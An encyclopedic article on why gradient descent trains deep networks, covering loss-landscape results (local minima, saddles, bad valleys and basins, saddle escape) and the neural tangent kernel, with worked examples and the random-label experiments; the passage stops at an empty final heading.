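# Loss-landscape analysis and the neural tangent kernel as explanations of why gradient descent trains deep networks

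## What needs explaining about training deep networks?

Loss-landscape analysis and the theory of the neural tangent kernel are two mathematical attempts to explain why gradient descent succeeds in training deep networks. A deep network computes its output in several layers of simple units, and training adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until the outputs match a set of examples. Gradient descent, the standard method, changes these numbers in small steps that reduce a measure of the error. The error forms a hilly surface, and a method that only goes downhill can end in any hollow, however shallow. In practice, it usually ends with an error close to zero. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, call it a long-standing question why deep networks seem so little affected by hollows where the error is high.

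Some theorists try to explain why gradient descent trains deep networks by studying the shape of the error surface, or loss landscape. Others use the neural tangent kernel to study very wide networks, whose weights hardly move from their random starting values, so the networks train almost like linear models.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A fully connected network, the simplest kind, passes an input vector x through a series of layers. Each layer except the last multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed non-linear function, called the activation, to every entry. The last layer only multiplies by a matrix. A common activation is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The entries of the matrices and constant vectors are the network's weights, which can be collected in a single vector θ. The width of a layer is the number of units (output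 entries) it has.

For n training examples with inputs xᵢ and targets yᵢ, the training loss is

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)),

where f_θ(x) is the network's output and ℓ measures the mismatch, for instance by the squared difference. Regarded as a function of all the weights at once, F is the loss landscape. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats the update

θ ← θ − η∇F(θ).

The gradient ∇F(θ) points in the direction of steepest increase, and the learning rate η scales the step. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through every example, so practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few random examples at each step.

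Proofs often replace the steps of gradient descent with a continuous motion called gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇F(θ), which is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. NYU Tandon's *Optimizing wide networks* (2022), a chapter of course notes, treats ordinary gradient descent as a discretised version of this flow. Gradient flow appeals to theorists because the loss can never rise along it, since dF/dt = −‖∇F‖², whereas finite steps can increase it.

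### Minima, saddles and a network with two weights

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so exact gradient descent stays there if it reaches one. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere. A local minimum has a loss no higher than that of any point in some neighbourhood of it, and it is a bad local minimum if its loss is higher than the global minimum's. A saddle is a critical point with points of both lower and higher loss arbitrarily close to it. How easily training leaves a saddle depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A saddle is strict if the Hessian there has a negative eigenvalue, which means the loss curves downward in some direction. Otherwise it is degenerate, and gradient descent can stay near it for a very long time.

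None of this would matter if the loss were convex, that is, if the straight line between two points on its graph never dipped below the graph. A convex function has no bad local minima. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and two weights are enough to see why. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, take as their toy example a network that multiplies its input by w and then by v, with no activation in between. With a single training example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is

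F(v, w) = (vw − 1)².

Its partial derivatives are 2w(vw − 1) with respect to v and 2v(vw − 1) with respect to w. Both are zero exactly when vw = 1 or v = w = 0. The critical points are therefore the two branches of the hyperbola vw = 1, where the loss is 0, and the origin, where it is 1.

The function is not convex, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0 while their midpoint, the origin, has loss 1. Along the diagonal v = w = t the loss is (t² − 1)², which falls as t moves away from zero, and along the diagonal v = −w = t it is (t² + 1)², which rises. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the origin is a strict saddle, not a local minimum. Every other critical point is a global minimum, so the function has no bad local minimum even though it is non-convex. Landscape theorists have hoped to find the same combination in networks of realistic size.

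The global minima here form a curve because the network has one more weight than it needs. A network is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data or to represent the target function. If a network has p weights and must match n numbers, a rough count of equations and unknowns suggests that the zero-loss set has dimension p − n, which is very large for a modern network. According to Sun and colleagues, practitioners find narrow networks hard to train and over-parameterised ones easy, which is why much of the theory treats width as the crucial condition.

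### The part of the error that time cannot remove

When training stops short of the best possible loss, there are two quite different reasons it might have done so. Write θ̂ for the weights at which it stopped, θ^∞ for the weights it would have reached in infinite time, and F* for the lowest possible loss. Sun and colleagues split the shortfall accordingly:

F(θ̂) − F* = [F(θ̂) − F(θ^∞)] + [F(θ^∞) − F*].

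More computing time would remove the first bracket, called the non-convergence error, but not the second, the infinite-time error. The shape of the landscape matters because the infinite-time error is zero if training converges to a local minimum and every local minimum is global.

The two-weight network has both kinds. Gradient flow that starts exactly on the line w = −v converges to the saddle at the origin, where the loss is 1. If it starts slightly off that line, it also approaches the saddle and slows down there, but then it moves away and the loss falls to 0. The two loss curves look alike for a while, so a plateau during training is poor evidence of a bad minimum.

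All of this concerns the training examples. The error on new data also depends on how well the best network of the given design could represent the true relationship, and on how well performance on the training set carries over to new examples (generalisation). These questions are separate from why training succeeds. An experiment from 2016 gives strong evidence against the idea that networks train easily because real data are orderly.

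### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on the true labels and then again on a copy of the data with random labels. Random labels bear no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. They had expected training on the random labels to fail to converge, or at least to slow down substantially. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, without explicit regularisation (devices such as penalties on large weights, meant to curb memorising). Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, here in reduced versions; the last two rows are fully connected networks with hidden layers of 512 units.

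| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy (%) | Random labels: training / test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 82.00 | 100.0 / 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |

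When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, training accuracy hardly changed, but test accuracy was no better than guessing. They had not retuned anything for the random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They then replaced the images with random noise, and the networks fitted that too. The networks began to converge sooner on noise than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because noise images lie further apart from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

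On ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in a thousand classes, the larger Inception V3 reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels and 99.53 per cent on the true ones. The fit to random labels was imperfect, but the settings had again not been adjusted. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, AlexNet did not converge on the random CIFAR-10 labels, while Inception and the fully connected networks still did. This failure shows that networks do not automatically fit arbitrary labels, but it is hard to read as evidence about the bare training loss, because the penalty adds a term to the loss and so changes the landscape.

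Capacity is part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. They construct the weights by hand. They project the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, choose a threshold for each hidden unit so that thresholds and projected points alternate, and solve n linear equations for the output weights. The equations always have a solution because their matrix is triangular with no zeros on the diagonal. This proves that weights with zero loss exist, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent, which doesn't follow this construction, would find any.

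The experiment became famous for challenging theories of generalisation, and discussion still centres on them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the challenge: if the networks were in effect a simple class of models, random labels should have produced a high training error, but they produced a low one. Zhang and colleagues also draw a conclusion that matters for the theory of training: whatever makes optimisation easy cannot be what makes networks generalise, since optimisation stays easy when generalisation is impossible. An account of training that relied on the labels following a learnable pattern would therefore fail to explain the random-label results.

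An explanation also cannot show that training succeeds for every network and every task. Blum and Rivest showed in 1988 that training is hard in the worst case, a result that *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts with the everyday success of gradient methods. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time. An explanation therefore needs some further assumption, and the NYU Tandon notes consider a few candidates. A lucky start is implausible, because if there were only one global minimum, the chance of landing near it would be exponentially small. Architectural devices such as skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, do make the landscape smoother, and the notes find some truth in that explanation. They pursue over-parameterisation,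 the idea that so many weight settings fit the data that a random start probably lies close to one of them. Every network in the table has at least 24 weights per training image, so the experiments are consistent with that idea but cannot distinguish it from the alternatives.

### Escaping bad points and avoiding them

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways to prove that training from a random start ends at a global minimum. An escape proof shows that, from almost every start, training gets away from any bad point it comes near. An avoidance proof shows that, from most starts, training never comes near a bad point. This second kind of proof allows for bad regions, even ones that training cannot leave, as long as few starts lead to them.

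The two-weight network allows a proof of each kind. Under gradient flow, v² and w² change at the same rate, −4vw(vw − 1), so v² − w² keeps its initial value.

The escape proof uses the fact that the loss cannot rise, which keeps vw bounded. Since v² − w² is fixed, v and w are bounded too, and the flow must settle at a critical point. The only bad critical point is the origin, where v² − w² = 0, so starts with v² ≠ w² can never end there. Starts on the line v = w, apart from the origin itself, run to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Only starts on the line w = −v can therefore end at the origin, and a random start has probability zero of lying exactly on that line.

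The avoidance proof ignores the saddle and looks at the slope along the path. The squared length of the gradient is 4(v² + w²)F. Since v² + w² is at least |v² − w²|, which keeps its initial value c, the loss obeys dF/dt ≤ −4cF, and hence

F(t) ≤ F(0)e^(−4ct).

From the start (2, 0), for example, c is 4 and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−16t). For this network and its single training example, the factor v² + w² is the tangent kernel, the central object of the kernel programme.

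The escape argument covers almost every starting point but gives no convergence rate, and a start at distance ε from the line of starting points that lead to the saddle takes time that grows like log(1/ε) to escape. The avoidance argument gives a rate without analyzing the rest of the landscape, but that rate is useful only when v² and w² start well apart.

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) summarizes the standard way to apply the escape method to larger problems. One proves that every local minimum is global and every saddle is strict. For a smooth loss, it follows that gradient descent with small random perturbations converges from a random start to a global minimum. This approach has worked well for matrix problems. But deep networks can have degenerate saddles, which violate the strict-saddle condition, and Sun and colleagues think avoidance is more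 promising for these networks.

Theorems about the landscape alone are also easy to overinterpret. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that every critical point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum, but cautions that gradient descent may still approach critical points inside that set. Measure zero does not rule this out, because the hyperbola vw = 1 also has zero area and gradient descent ends on it from almost every starting point.

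### Two programmes

The landscape programme grew out of a dispute of the late 1980s. In the expanded edition of *Perceptrons*, which Liu (2023), in *Reading Perceptrons*, dates to 1988, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert complained that enthusiasts for neural networks wrote as if getting trapped were "rarely a serious problem", and conjectured that the problem would get worse as the number of inputs grew. Sontag and Sussmann, in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, constructed a bad local minimum for a network with no hidden layer, using 125 training examples, four weights and a threshold. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, observed that the enthusiasts had support from simulations but no analytical results. They supplied the first, proving that networks without activations have no bad local minima when they have a single hidden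 layer. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, extended this result to any depth. The programme has since aimed to prove that the loss landscapes of realistic networks have nowhere bad for a downhill method to stop. Even without bad local minima, Baldi and Hornik noted, gradient descent could stick at a saddle, although they thought this unlikely with the noisy updates used in practice.

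The kernel programme dates from 2018, when Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel. It is an avoidance argument, based on the claim that in a sufficiently wide network with suitable random initial weights, each weight needs to move so little that the network stays close to a linear model, whose loss is convex, until it has fitted the data. Du and Rangarajan (2022), in *Global convergence of Gradient Descent*, lecture notes on the results of 2018 and 2019, give the typical theorem: if the width of every layer is at least some polynomial in the number of examples, gradient descent from a random start finds an approximate global minimum in polynomial time. They present this as a remedy for landscape analysis, which in their view had failed to show why gradient descent gets there. How well this remedy works depends on whether real networks are wide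 enough, and their weights move little enough, for the theorem to apply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, notes that the founding papers identify a regime in which training provably works, but do not claim that all useful networks train in it.

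## When is every local minimum a global minimum?

Researchers studying loss landscapes first tried to prove that every local minimum of the training loss is a global minimum. This is true of networks without activations under very mild conditions, but it can fail for networks with activations, however wide they are. For those networks, theorists have had to prove weaker properties or change the loss.

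### Linear networks

A linear network has several layers but no activations, so it computes W_L⋯W₂W₁x and can represent only linear functions of its input. Its loss is still non-convex because the weights multiply one another, as in the two-weight example (vw − 1)². Baldi and Hornik proved that every local minimum of the squared loss is global when the network has a single hidden layer that is narrower than the input and output layers. They conjectured that the result extends to deeper networks, and Kawaguchi proved this for layers of any width. Kawaguchi also proved that every critical point that is not a global minimum is a saddle, although some saddles are degenerate when there are two or more hidden layers.

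Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, found a simpler proof, which treats the product of the layers as one matrix. Let the columns of X be the training inputs and the columns of Y the targets, and let p be the smallest width of any layer, counting the input and the output. The product R = W_L⋯W₁ has rank at most p, and every matrix of the right shape with rank at most p is such a product. Training the deep network therefore has the same lowest loss as the problem

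minimise ‖RX − Y‖² over all R with rank(R) ≤ p.

It remains to show that splitting R into layers creates no new bad minima, and that the one-matrix problem has none to begin with.

Suppose the deep network is at a local minimum where R has rank exactly p. Small changes to the layers can then produce any small change to R that respects the rank limit, so R is also a local minimum of the one-matrix problem. This can fail when R has lower rank. If W₁ is the row (1, 0) and W₂ is a column of two zeros, R is zero, and small changes to the layers produce only matrices whose rows are nearly parallel to (1, 0). They can't produce a tiny matrix with rows parallel to (0, 1), even though it might have a lower loss. Lu and Kawaguchi handle this case by changing one layer at a time. With the other layers fixed, the loss is an ordinary least-squares problem, whose minimisers form a flat set. They move each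 layer a tiny distance within its set until R has rank p. The loss stays the same and the new point is still a local minimum, so the argument for rank p applies. This part of the proof requires X and Y to have full row rank, meaning that no input coordinate is a linear combination of the others across the training set, and likewise for the targets.

The standard argument for the one-matrix problem uses a change of variables to reduce it to approximating a fixed matrix M by a matrix of rank at most p. At a critical point, the approximation keeps some of M's singular directions and drops the rest. Suppose it keeps a direction with singular value s and drops one with a larger value t. Rotating the kept direction towards the dropped one by a small angle φ lowers the squared error by (t² − s²)sin²φ, so the point is a saddle. If the approximation has rank below p, adding a dropped direction with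 a nonzero singular value also lowers the error. Every local minimum is therefore a best approximation.

*Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) reduced the deep problem to the two-layer one for more general losses and, for the squared loss, removed the remaining conditions on the data. However, Sun and colleagues consider the linear theorems weak evidence about practical networks. Fitting a linear function does not require several layers. The theorems also hold for both narrow and wide networks, so they cannot explain why wide ones are easier to train.

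### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to describe ReLU networks with the mathematics of disordered magnets. Their starting point is an exact formula. In a ReLU network with one output, signals travel from the inputs to the output along a great many paths, each of which passes through one unit per layer. A path is active if every ReLU on it lets the signal through. Up to a scaling constant, the output is

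Σ (input at the start of the path) × (1 if the path is active, 0 if not) × (product of the weights on the path),

where the sum runs over all paths. Choromanska and colleagues then made five assumptions to turn this into a function that physicists and probabilists had already analysed.

| Assumption | In a real network |
|---|---|
| Each path has its own input, an independent Gaussian random number | All paths that start at the same input coordinate carry the same number |
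| Each path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs | The inputs and the weights determine which paths are active |
| A small set of distinct weights can replace the full set with little change in the predictions | Experiments support this in part: in some large networks up to 95 per cent of the weights were redundant |
| The distinct weights are spread so evenly that every product of them occurs about equally often | Every layer would have to use the same stock of values in the same proportions |
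| The squares of the weights have a fixed sum | Ordinary training imposes no such constraint |

For a network with H layers of weights, the loss becomes, up to constants,

L(w) = Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁}⋯w_{i_H},

where the coefficients X are independent Gaussian random numbers and w lies on a sphere. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose spins point in irregular directions. Its low critical points lie in layers within a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band falls exponentially as the network grows. Saddles with many downward directions tend to lie higher than local minima do. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends up in the band, where all the minima are about equally good, and their simulations of real networks showed similar behaviour.

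The assumptions about paths are the hardest to defend. Kawaguchi points out that they remove both the targets and the non-linearity from the loss. For the absolute error, Choromanska and colleagues set the two labels to S and −S, where S is the largest output the network can produce. The error is then S minus or plus the output. Since the Gaussian coefficients are as likely to be positive as negative, the sign makes no statistical difference, and the landscape is statistically the same for true and random labels. This agrees with the random-label experiments, but only because the assumptions remove the labels. Choromanska and colleagues also proved that the global minimum becomes harder to find as the network grows, which fits those experiments less well, because the large networks in them fitted every random label.

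In 2015 Choromanska and her co-workers posed removing these assumptions as an open problem. Kawaguchi discarded most of them, keeping only the assumption that paths are active at random, with equal probability and independently of the inputs and weights. He concluded that every local minimum is global. However, averaging over this random activity replaces each path's on-off switch with a constant, so he was in effect analysing a linear network again. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the spin-glass calculation beyond ReLU, but called the original assumptions "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers have more recently stopped deriving an explicit link to networks and instead use spin-glass-like functions as a tractable setting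 for studying gradient descent in high dimensions.

### A claim about width that proved false

Neither approach gives width the role it seems to have in practice. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, cite evidence from pruning, which can remove most of a trained network's weights without much effect on the error. A small network can therefore fit the data, but the same network often does much worse when trained from random weights. This suggests that narrow networks are limited more by optimisation than by what they can represent.

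In 1995, Xiao-Hu Yu and Guo-An Chen published a theorem that appeared to explain this for networks with one hidden layer. They considered the squared loss and the sigmoid activation, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). They claimed that every local minimum is global if the hidden layer has at least n neurons (units) and some input coordinate takes a different value in each of the n examples. A survey the following year presented a version of this claim as a main result of the field, and later theorists hoped to extend it to deep networks.

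Most of Yu and Chen's argument is sound. Write the outputs of the m hidden neurons on the n examples as an m × n matrix Z. If Z has rank n, the output weights v can produce any n numbers, so some choice of v fits the targets exactly. With the hidden weights fixed, the loss is convex in v, so moving v in a straight line towards that choice steadily lowers the loss to zero. A point where Z has rank n therefore can't be a bad local minimum. Where the rank is lower, an arbitrarily small change to the hidden weights raises it to n. So every point is arbitrarily close to the start of a strictly descending path to a global minimum. Yu and Chen concluded from this that no point can be a bad local minimum.

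That last step is a mistake, as Sun and colleagues show with one hidden neuron and one training example. The input and the target are both 1 and the activation is φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, so the loss is

F(v, w) = (1 − vφ(w))² = (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)².

At (1, 1) the loss is 1. As long as v is positive, the term v(w − 1)²/8 cannot be negative, so no nearby point has a lower loss. The point is a bad local minimum, because the loss is 0 at v = −2, w = 3. Even so, a descending path to zero loss starts close by. Moving w from 1 to 1 + δ raises the loss slightly above 1. Decreasing v from there lowers the loss steadily until it reaches 0 at v = −8/δ², but the loss does not fall below 1 until v has passed zero, a whole unit away. The definition of a local minimum concerns only nearby points, so (1, 1) is still a local minimum despite this path.

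With one neuron and one training example, bad local minima exist exactly when the activation has a local minimum or maximum at which its value is zero. The sigmoid has no such point, so this case reveals a gap in the proof but doesn't refute the claim. Ding, Li and Sun (2019) refuted the claim in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*. They had at first conjectured that it was true for a large set of activations, including all smooth, strictly increasing ones. They could prove that there were no bad minima for one training example and, under stricter conditions, for two. The proof failed for three examples and three neurons, and that failure led them to a counterexample.

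A small example shows why extra neurons do not rule out bad local minima. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 0, 3 and 0, and the hidden layer has m sigmoid neurons, where m is at least 3. Every input weight is 0, every bias (the constant a neuron adds to its input) is −1, and the output weights all equal the positive value that makes the network output 1 for every input. The mean squared error is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, although a network this wide can fit the three targets exactly. The sigmoid curves upwards wherever its argument is negative. After a small enough change to the weights and biases, the arguments are still negative at all three inputs and the output weights are still positive, so the network's function is still flat or curves upwards over that range. No such function fits these targets better than the constant 1, so the original setting is a bad local minimum for every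 m of at least 3.

Ding and colleagues apply the same principle to deep networks. They choose weights at which every small change moves the outputs, to leading order, into one half of the space of possible outputs, and place the targets in the other half. The theorem holds for almost all inputs and for any depth and width, provided the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation must have non-zero value, slope and curvature at some point, as the sigmoid does. A companion theorem covers activations with a straight segment, such as the ReLU.

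The main theorem guarantees a bad minimum only for some targets, and those targets may be very special. Ding and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, a single input coordinate and more than five examples, where bad minima exist for a set of targets with positive volume. The main theorem also requires d²/2 + 3d/2 < n, where d is the input dimension and n is the number of examples. The fully connected networks in the random-label experiments received 2,352 numbers per image, so the condition would require about 2.8 million examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The theorem therefore rules out a general proof that width removes bad minima, but it does not establish that the landscape of any particular image classifier has them. Ding and colleagues also stress that it does not imply that wide networks are hard to train.

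### Bad valleys and bad basins

The bad minimum in the three-example network belongs to a plateau of bad minima, which a path can leave without the loss ever increasing. Gradually raising all the biases from −1 to 1, while reducing the output weights to keep the output at 1, leaves the loss at 2. Once the biases are positive, the sigmoids curve downwards, so giving two of the neurons small, opposite input weights lowers the loss.

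Bad valleys and bad basins are two kinds of region from which every path to a global minimum must go uphill at some point. A bad valley is a connected component of the set {θ : F(θ) ≤ c}, for some loss level c, that contains no global minimum. If a landscape has no bad valleys, there is a path from any point to a global minimum along which the loss never exceeds its starting value. A bad basin is a closed and bounded set that contains no global minimum, where every point just outside the set has a higher loss than every point inside.

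Having no bad valleys is a stronger property than having no bad basins, since every bad basin contains a bad valley. A bad valley can exist without a bad basin because valleys, unlike basins, can be unbounded. For example, a curve might have its global minimum on the left, a hill in the middle, and a slope on the right that descends forever towards a height above that minimum. The right-hand side is a bad valley, but the curve has no bad basin. Neither property rules out bad local minima on plateaus like the one in the three-example network.

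For fully connected networks of any depth, both properties follow if the last hidden layer has at least n neurons, under different conditions on the activation. Quynh Nguyen's 2019 theorem, as Sun and colleagues state it, rules out bad valleys when the training inputs are distinct. The activation must be strictly monotonic, take every real value, and not equal any finite sum of shifted, rescaled copies of itself. These conditions exclude the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, and the ReLU, which is flat for negative arguments. Li and colleagues require only a continuous activation, a loss that is convex in the network's output, such as the squared loss or cross-entropy, and inputs that differ in some coordinate. Their theorem covers the sigmoid, the ReLU and non-monotonic activations such as the sine, but it rules out only bad basins. Whether a single theorem could include both results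 was an open question when Sun and colleagues wrote their survey.

Li and colleagues use the 1995 argument to prove something it can support, that the loss has no bad basins. For a large class of smooth activations, a tiny change to the parameters gives Z rank n, and a strictly descending path then leads to a global minimum. Suppose the change starts from a point in a bad basin. The basin is surrounded by a wall where the loss exceeds every value inside by at least some amount ε. A small enough change raises the loss by less than ε, so the descending path cannot cross the wall, yet it would have to do so to reach a global minimum. This contradiction rules out bad basins. It does not rule out plateaus with an open edge, because they have no complete wall. To extend the result to all continuous activations, Li and colleagues approximate them by smooth ones from this class and prove that the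 absence of bad basins still holds in the limit.

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, examine how widening a network can open such exits. One can split a hidden neuron into several copies with the same input weights and divide its output weight among them, in shares that sum to one but may be negative. The network still computes the same function, but a single critical point becomes a plateau of critical points. When the original point is a non-degenerate local minimum, the plateau contains saddles except in special cases where the loss is insensitive to changes in the split neuron. In the three-example network, for example, a copy with a negative output weight curves downwards, which is the bend needed to fit the targets.

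For any n distinct scalar inputs, Li and colleagues construct targets and an activation for which a network with n − 1 hidden neurons has a bad minimum strictly lower than every point around it, which is a bad basin consisting of a single point. They also give a smaller example with the Swish activation, z/(1 + e^(−z)), one hidden neuron and three training examples. The inputs are 0.1, 2 and 3, and the targets are about −99.95, −1.18 and 6.51. When the input and output weights are both 1, the network is at a strict local minimum where the squared errors add up to about 10,022. When the input weight is −12.8 and the output weight is 360, they add up to about 44. Li and colleagues chose the data to produce a bad minimum, so the result does not mean that every network with fewer than n neurons has one.

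### Removing bad minima with one extra neuron

Theorists can also change the loss until the original goal becomes provable. In 2018 Shiyu Liang and three colleagues showed, for binary classification, that one additional neuron is enough. Sun and colleagues describe the construction. The new neuron connects the input directly to the output and has an exponential activation, so the network computes

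f_θ(x) + a·exp(u·x + b),

and the loss gains a regulariser, the penalty λa²/2. The original network can have any depth and width, as long as some setting of its weights classifies every training example correctly.

The extra neuron contributes nothing at a local minimum. Let ℓᵢ′ be the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the network's output, and let g = Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ exp(u·xᵢ + b). The derivative of the total loss with respect to b is ag, and the derivative with respect to a is g + λa. Both are zero at a critical point. Multiplying g + λa = 0 by a gives ag + λa² = 0, and since ag = 0, a must be 0.

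When a is 0, the loss does not depend on u or b. Small changes to u and b therefore lead to other local minima, and g must be zero at all of them. If the training inputs are distinct, the exponentials are linearly independent as functions of u, so g can be zero throughout a region only if every slope ℓᵢ′ is zero. If the loss is convex in the output, each example then has its lowest possible loss, and the weights θ are a global minimum of the original loss. At a bad minimum of the original loss, some slopes are not zero, so with the extra neuron there is always a direction in which the loss falls.

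Along that direction, the loss may keep falling towards a poor value as the weights grow without limit. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, rule this out with a penalty on every weight and a hidden layer of at least n + 1 neurons, each of which squares the output of a ReLU. For almost all sufficiently small penalties, every local minimum then classifies all the training examples correctly. These results prove that a landscape can be engineered to have good minima, but they explain little about why ordinary networks train, because those networks train without the special neurons and penalties.

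### The required width and networks in use

Requiring n neurons in the last hidden layer is modest compared with the convergence proofs for very wide networks, which in 2019 needed at least on the order of n⁶ neurons by Ding and colleagues' count. Li and colleagues consider their condition close to practice. The ImageNet competition data contain about 1.2 million training images, and the widest layers of the image classifiers VGG and Inception have 3 million and 1.3 million neurons. These layers come early in the network, but an extension of the theorem covers this case if no later layer is wider than the one before it and the later activations are monotonic. A more serious difference is that the layers are convolutional, so many neurons share weights. The theorem is about fully connected layers, whose weights can all vary separately.

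The fully connected networks in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments had only about a hundredth of the required width. The network with one hidden layer had 1.2 million weights and would have needed about 118 million to satisfy the condition. These networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, so gradient descent can fit arbitrary labels at widths where no theorem rules out bad basins.

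## Does a landscape without bad minima guarantee success?

Gradient descent can fail even when the loss has no bad local minima. It may stay near a saddle for an impractically long time, or the weights may grow without bound while the loss levels off at a suboptimal value. Theorems that guarantee success therefore need further conditions, most importantly that every saddle is strict.

### Escaping strict saddles

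Near a strict saddle, a loss with two weights, x and y, can look like x² − y². With a learning rate of 1/4, each step of gradient descent halves x and multiplies y by 3/2. Gradient descent converges to the saddle only if y starts at exactly 0. From y = 0.001, it takes about 17 steps for y to reach 1.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that the same thing happens at strict saddles in general. Close to the saddle, the points from which gradient descent never leaves lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have zero volume. Any run that converges to the saddle must eventually land on this surface. If the learning rate is small enough, each step is a smooth, invertible map whose inverse takes sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The starting points that lead to the saddle therefore also have zero volume,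 so a random start has probability zero of being one of them. A later paper, *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016), extends this result to saddles that form continuous sets and to some functions whose gradient changes arbitrarily fast far from the origin.

If every local minimum is also global, a run that converges from a random start must then end at a global minimum, but the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. To get a limit, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, add noise, a small random vector, to every step. When the gradient is large, the step lowers the loss anyway. Near a strict saddle, the noise pushes the iterate slightly downhill, and the gradient then amplifies this displacement. Near a local minimum, the method stays close for a long time. Combining the three cases gives a polynomial bound on the number of steps.

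In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) add noise to gradient descent only when the gradient is small and the last random push was some time ago. They show that gradient descent stays stuck only if it starts in a thin band around the saddle, and that a random push is very unlikely to land there. Their method finds a point where the gradient has length at most ε and the loss has almost no downward curvature. Apart from logarithmic factors, this takes no longer than ordinary gradient descent needs to find any point with a gradient that small.

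| Theorem | Source of randomness | Guarantee | Steps for d weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Noise in every step | Ends near a local minimum, with high probability | Polynomial in d, with a power of at least 4 |
| Lee and colleagues | The start only | Does not converge to a strict saddle, with probability 1 | No bound |
| Jin and colleagues | Occasional random pushes | Reaches a point with a small gradient and almost no downward curvature, with high probability | About log⁴(d)/ε² |

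The dependence on d matters for networks because they have so many weights. The reduced Inception network in the random-label experiments had 1.65 million, so d⁴ is about 7 × 10²⁴, while log⁴(d) is about 42,000. These bounds omit constants and the smoothness of the loss, so they do not predict running times. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the analysis to stochastic gradients with added perturbations, where the number of steps grows like 1/ε⁴.

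Some of the other conditions are hard for networks to meet. Ge and colleagues require the loss to curve upwards in every direction around each local minimum. Even the two-weight loss (vw − 1)² violates this, because its minima form a curve along which the loss is flat. Ge and colleagues also require noise in every direction. Sampling examples makes stochastic gradient descent noisy, but Lee and colleagues point out that this noise often has too little variance in some directions.

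### Exponential waits at strict saddles

Without noise, gradient descent can take exponentially long to escape saddle points, even if every saddle is strict. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function of d variables with 2ᵈ symmetric local minima. Gradient descent passes close to d saddles in turn on the way to any of these minima.

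At each saddle, one coordinate has to grow while the coordinates needed for later escapes shrink. Suppose a later coordinate halves at every step for t steps, then grows by half at every step once it is the one needed for escape. It needs about 1.7t steps to recover its former size. The wait grows by a similar factor from each saddle to the next, so the total time is exponential in d. A random push restores the coordinate to a fixed size, so perturbed gradient descent spends about the same time at each saddle and finishes in polynomial time.

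The result holds for ordinary random starting points, whether drawn uniformly from a cube or from a Gaussian. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) shows that gradient descent can take exponential time even with two variables. However, these functions were designed to make gradient descent slow, and neither is the loss of a neural network.

### Degenerate saddles and depth

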